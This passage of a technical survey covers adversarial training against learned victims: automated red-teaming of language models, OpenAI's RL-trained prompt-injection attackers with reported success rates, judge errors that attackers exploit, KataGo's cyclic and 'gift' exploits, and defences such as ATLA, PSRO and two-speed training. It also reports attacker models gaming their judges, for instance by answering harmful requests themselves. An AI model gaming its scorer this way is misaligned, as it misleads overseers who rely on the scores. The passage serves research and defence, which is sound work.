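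The researchers also fitted the function to conversations with the smallest Gemma 3 and used it against Gemma 4 31B, a newer model. It reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice. Values learned against one victim are not strictly correct for another, but a search only has to rank conversations by how promising they are, and the two models were apparently similar enough for the ranking to remain useful.

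### When the scorer is wrong

The attacker maximises the judge's score, whether or not the victim really failed. Suppose one attack causes a real failure 10% of the time, and another never does but fools the judge into recording a failure 30% of the time. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the second attack has three times the value of the first, so the attacker does better by using it.

False credit matters most when real successes are rare. If one attempt in a thousand is a real success and the judge wrongly credits 1% of failures, about ten of every eleven credited attempts are false. GRPO gives a false success in an otherwise unsuccessful group the same large advantage as a real one. Reporting the highest score in a long audit is risky for a similar reason. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, independently of one another, an audit with 96 such replies would have a 62%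 chance of at least one false alarm.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors in attacks on safeguards for a financial company's language models. The researchers selected 274 attacks that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted as successes, but whose written justifications suggested that the victim might have done something other than what the attack was meant to cause. One researcher reviewed all 274 and found that none had achieved its goal. Because the team chose cases that looked doubtful, the result doesn't show how often the judge is wrong overall.

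A second judge rejected 81% of these false successes, compared with about a third of all the successes that Opus had credited. Another, smaller judge, trained on Opus's verdicts, agreed with Opus on 92% of cases. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the smaller judge may also have learned Opus's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues point out that a judge's error does not prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, saw that in attacks over several messages, the attacker often began to answer the harmful request instead of getting the victim to answer it. They now score such messages zero.

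Another safeguard is to train with one scorer and test with another. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained attackers with a language model as judge, then used separate detectors to test them on goals absent from training. The trained attackers did better than the untrained model, so they had learned more than how to score well with one judge. The victims were small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

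### Attackers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to test its browser agent. The attacker can try an attack in a simulator, which returns the victim's actions and private reasoning. It can therefore sample from $T_\alpha$ and revise its message before committing to an attack. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who don't see the victim's reasoning.

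According to OpenAI, the attacker found a new class of attacks, and the company trained a new version of the agent against them and released it to all users. The account gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how much safer the new version is. OpenAI also says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project at the same company. GPT-Red trained against many victims that were learning at the same time, so its training problem was not a fixed MDP. The researchers also tried training attackers alone. These attackers did well mainly against the victim they had trained on and were more likely to settle on a few kinds of attack, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. To discourage cheating, the main training gave no reward for an attack that changed anything a real attacker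 couldn't control.

After training, GPT-Red attacked frozen models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red could query the victim repeatedly while it prepared each attack. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans without such access and improved greatly with it, so part of GPT-Red's lead comes from practice on the victim. The 84% figure is also for a model that is no longer current.

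OpenAI trained the newer GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red. It reports that one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. For indirect injections, which are hidden in material the model reads, Wallace and colleagues report an average success rate below 4% against GPT-5.6. Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker succeeded in 18.3% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures don't contradict each other, because the tasks differed and the versions of GPT-5.6 may have too. Still, a model's resistance to the attacker that helped train it is weak evidence that it will resist a different one.

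## What happens when the victim is changed

A developer who discovers an attack can retrain the victim, which changes $\pi_\nu$. The attacker's Q-function averages over the actions of the old $\pi_\nu$, so it no longer predicts the attacker's return.

In the two-state game, the best attack waits in X until the game reaches Y and then strikes, because the victim plays $r$ in Y with probability 0.9. Suppose the developer lowers this probability to 0.1 and changes nothing else. The old attack's value $w$ from X now satisfies

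$$w = 0.9\left[0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2\,w\right], \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{0.072}{0.82} \approx 0.09,$$

although the old Q-function still gives 0.79. An attacker that retrains learns to strike in X immediately, which earns 0.2.

A developer who tests the repair only against the old attack would measure 0.09 and miss the remaining weakness. The old attack's return is only a lower bound on what a best response earns. The two numbers can even move in opposite directions. Retraining a neural network to act differently in one state can change what it does in others. Suppose the repair also raises the chance of $r$ in X from 0.2 to 0.95:

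| Victim | Chance of $r$ in X | Chance of $r$ in Y | Old attack earns | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| repaired | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| repaired, with a side effect | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Judged by the old attack, the last victim is the safest of the three, but it is the easiest to beat.

### A victim that keeps learning

Repairing the victim once gives the attacker a new induced MDP, and the attacker can start again. If the victim learns during the attack, the attacker's environment is non-stationary: its transition probabilities keep changing. The usual convergence guarantees then no longer hold, because there is no fixed $Q^*$ for the attacker's estimates to approach.

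If the victim changes slowly, an attacker that knows the victim's current probabilities can keep its value table close to correct. Suppose the correct table changes by at most $d$ in any entry between sweeps of value iteration. Each sweep multiplies the attacker's error by at most $\gamma$, and the victim's change then adds at most $d$, so in the long run the error is at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100d$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

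An attacker that learns from play also has to forget its old experience. If it uses a learning rate of $1/n$ for its $n$th strike in Y, which meets the usual conditions for convergence, its estimate is the average of all the rewards it has received there. After 1,000 strikes against the original victim and 1,000 against the repaired one, the estimate is about 0.5, while the true value is 0.1. The attacker would need more than 5,000 strikes against the repaired victim before striking in X looked better than waiting. With a constant learning rate, the attacker forgets faster, but its estimate keeps fluctuating even if the victim is frozen.

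### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the runner in You Shall Not Pass by training it further against the attacker that lies on the ground. One copy faced only this attacker, and another faced either the attacker or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each episode. The attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both copies.

The first copy lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The second did better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% against the original runner.

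New attackers trained against the two repaired runners won at least as often as the first attacker had. Like the first attacker, they lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner instead of making it fall without contact. They also beat the original runner, so the weakness to tripping probably existed before the retraining, which seems to have removed only the weakness to the first attack. Gleave and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining might protect against a range of attackers, but they report only one round, in one game.

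### KataGo's repairs

From December 2022, KataGo's official training started 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. Wang and colleagues found that their old attacker won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, using about half as much computation as its original training. The attacker won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games with 100,000 visits, still by capturing a ring of stones. Each percentage point of win rate took more computation than it had against the unrepaired program. They therefore think it plausible that giving KataGo much more training of this kind could make exploiting it require too much computation to be practical.

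Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In each case they trained new attackers against the defended program:

| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
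| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| after nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| after nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| transformer network | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

**Training on chosen positions.** The first three rows concern KataGo's own defence. By then, its developer had added more cyclic positions, and games starting from chosen positions made up a few tenths of a percent of training. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, so a group of the attacker's stones that was effectively dead survives. Training this attacker took only 6% as much computation as training the victim. The attack works less well when KataGo searches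 more.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to its training. The network from May 2024 still lost most of its games against another cyclic attacker, which gets KataGo to form a larger ring.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the victim and training the attacker for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new victim. With at least 16 visits per move, each victim usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the ninth-round attacker still won 42% of its games against the final victim, even when the victim used 65,536 visits per move.

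The separately trained attacker had never played against the intermediate victims. It was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final victim, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits the attacker won only 4%, so the nine rounds made the program harder to attack when it searched more.

Three of the intermediate victims had looked robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The last attacker beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

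KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. A cyclic attacker trained further against it won 78% of games when it used 65,536 visits. The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% when it used 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause. Training by self-play remains a likely cause, although the experiment doesn't test that directly.

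All three defences protect against a known attack with little computation, but small changes to the attack make it work again. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the victims, so faster ways to find attacks would help a developer defend against more of them.

These tests cover KataGo up to May 2024. A match in July 2026 tested its ordinary playing strength more recently. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*). Shin lost the first game badly and won the third by 11.5 points. The Korea JoongAng Daily reports that he won the second by 4.5 points and that the handicap was worth roughly 18 points. Both winning margins were smaller than the handicap, so KataGo is probably still stronger than any human in an even game.

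The newspaper's account of the second game describes a long standard opening and a fight in the centre, not a cyclic attack, so the match gives little evidence about KataGo's defences.

### Training the victim and the attacker together

Some training methods prepare the victim for attackers that adapt to it. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper on false observations, switches between training the attacker against a frozen victim and training the victim against a frozen attacker. The victim's learning problem is partially observable, so the researchers also tested victims with an LSTM memory.

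*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes ATLA as a way to approximate an equilibrium between attacker and victim, and says it takes twice as many training steps. Zhang and colleagues support the method with experiments but don't prove that the alternating training converges. In those experiments, each turn was a single PPO update, so neither side was trained to a full best response.

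The table shows each victim's lowest average score under six kinds of attack. The smoothness penalty discourages the victim from changing its action when its observation changes slightly.

| Task | Ordinary training | ATLA with memory | Smoothness penalty | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,224 | 1,076 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 3,219 | 2,908 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 2,485 | 3,028 | 4,806 |
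| Ant | −872 | 716 | 2,511 | 3,765 |

ATLA with memory improved on ordinary training in every task, but the penalty alone did better in HalfCheetah and Ant. Combining the two worked best in every task. However, the Ant victim in the last column later did far worse against PA-AD, so its results against the six attacks had greatly overstated its robustness.

**Policy-space response oracles** (PSRO), a method Lanctot and others introduced in 2017, keeps every policy that each side has learned. It measures how the stored policies perform against one another and finds an equilibrium mixture for each side. Each side then trains a best response to the other's mixture and adds it to its collection.

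In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both collections contain only rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the next addition is scissors. Once all three moves are in the collections, the equilibrium mixture plays each with probability one third, and no new response can improve on it. Keeping the old policies thus avoids the cycling that can occur in self-play.

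The same argument works for any zero-sum game with finitely many deterministic policies, provided every best response is exact. Each round either adds a new policy or shows that neither side can gain, in which case the mixtures are an equilibrium. But the number of policies may be enormous, and training a neural network rarely produces an exact best response. If the opponent draws one stored policy for a whole game, the responding player doesn't know which one it faces and may need memory to work it out.

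Wang and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind may be more robust than self-play but need more computation. Liu and colleagues object that solving one best-response problem after another takes a lot of computation and that these methods have no proven bound on how long they take.

### Two speeds of learning

Liu and colleagues prove such a bound for a different method. They allow the attacker only partial control of the other player. At each step, that player follows the attacker's policy with probability $\kappa$ and its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ otherwise:

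$$(1-\kappa)\,\hat\pi_\alpha(a \mid s) + \kappa\,\pi_\alpha(a \mid s).$$

Full control is the case $\kappa = 1$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack can lower the victim's value by at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is loose, like the earlier bounds of this form. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is informative only if $\kappa$ is below 0.005.

In the first version of the training method, the attacker computes a full best response before each small gradient step by the victim. Suppose the victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The attacker answers with paper, which earns 0.1. A gradient step with a step size of 0.02 lowers the victim's rock to 38% and raises its scissors to 32%, and the attacker's best return falls to 0.06. If the victim instead switched to its own best response, it would play scissors every time, and the attacker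 could win every round with rock.

Liu and colleagues compared this method in rock-paper-scissors with four others that update both sides at the same speed. Those four use either gradient steps or full best responses, and update the two sides either simultaneously or in turn. Only the method with different speeds brought the victim's exploitability close to zero.

Their second version replaces the full best response with a gradient step that is much larger than the victim's. For both versions, they prove that after enough rounds $T$,

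$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu^t) \le \min_{\pi_\nu}\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) + \delta,$$

where $\text{Expl}$ is the best return an attacker with this much control can achieve. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with $1/\delta$, the numbers of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a measure of how well the starting states cover the states that matter. In the second version, the attacker's step size is proportional to $\delta^4$ and the victim's to $\delta^8$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the attacker's steps are therefore about 10,000 times as large, apart from constant factors.

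The proof assumes the players store their policies in tables and use exact gradients, and that the coverage measure is finite. The guarantee applies to the average over training, so to get it a developer would have to pick a victim at random from all the rounds. The victim from the last round could be worse, although Liu and colleagues say known techniques extend the result to it.

The theorem does not cover neural networks, but the researchers also tested the method on them in simulated sumo wrestling. New attackers scored lower against victims trained at two speeds than against victims from single-speed training, self-play or fictitious play, in which each side responds to the other's average past behaviour.

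### Opponents that react to the attacker

If the victim adapts to the attacker, the attacker also has to consider how its play today will change the victim tomorrow. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study a learner in this position. In episode $t$, the opponent's policy is $f_t(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)$, a reaction to all the policies the learner has used so far. They measure the learner's loss by its policy regret:

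$$\max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V^{\pi,\,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)} - V^{\pi_t,\,f_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)}\right].$$

The first term is the reward the learner would have earned by using a single policy $\pi$ from the start, with the opponent reacting to $\pi$. The more common external regret holds the opponent's actual behaviour fixed.

Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between external regret and policy regret. If each round is an episode and there is no discounting, a learner that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Given the opponent's actual moves, no other fixed choice would have earned more, so the external regret is zero. But a learner that always cooperated would have earned 3 per round, so the policy regret over $T$ rounds is $3T - (T+4) = 2T - 4$.

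How small a learner can keep its policy regret depends on the opponent. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of the learner's actions and $H$ the number of steps per episode:

| Opponent | Policy regret over $T$ episodes |
|---|---|
| unlimited memory | proportional to $T$ in the worst case |
| limited memory, rule for reacting may change | at least of order $\sqrt{T(SA)^H}$ in the worst case |
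| limited memory, fixed rule | at least of order $\min(T, A^{HS})$ in the worst case |
| limited memory, fixed rule, similar reactions to similar policies | at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ |
| no memory, fixed rule | the ordinary regret of a single-agent MDP |

The last row describes the frozen victim. In the first row, the opponent can remember the learner's first policy and forever punish the learner for a bad choice, so the average loss per episode never shrinks.

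The second row includes opponents that ignore the learner and switch between policies on an arbitrary schedule. A developer could create this problem by changing the victim between games without notice, but releases months apart would give the attacker time to retrain. In the third row, the learner may have to try a large share of its deterministic policies. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are $2^{100}$ of them.

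The fourth row is the positive result. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithms have an average loss per episode that shrinks towards zero in games with finitely many states and actions where the learner sees the opponent's actions.

A network that trains on every game it plays has unlimited memory in this sense, because its weights depend on all of them. But the first row shows only that, for every learner, some opponent with unlimited memory causes this loss, so a particular victim may still be easy to exploit while it learns.
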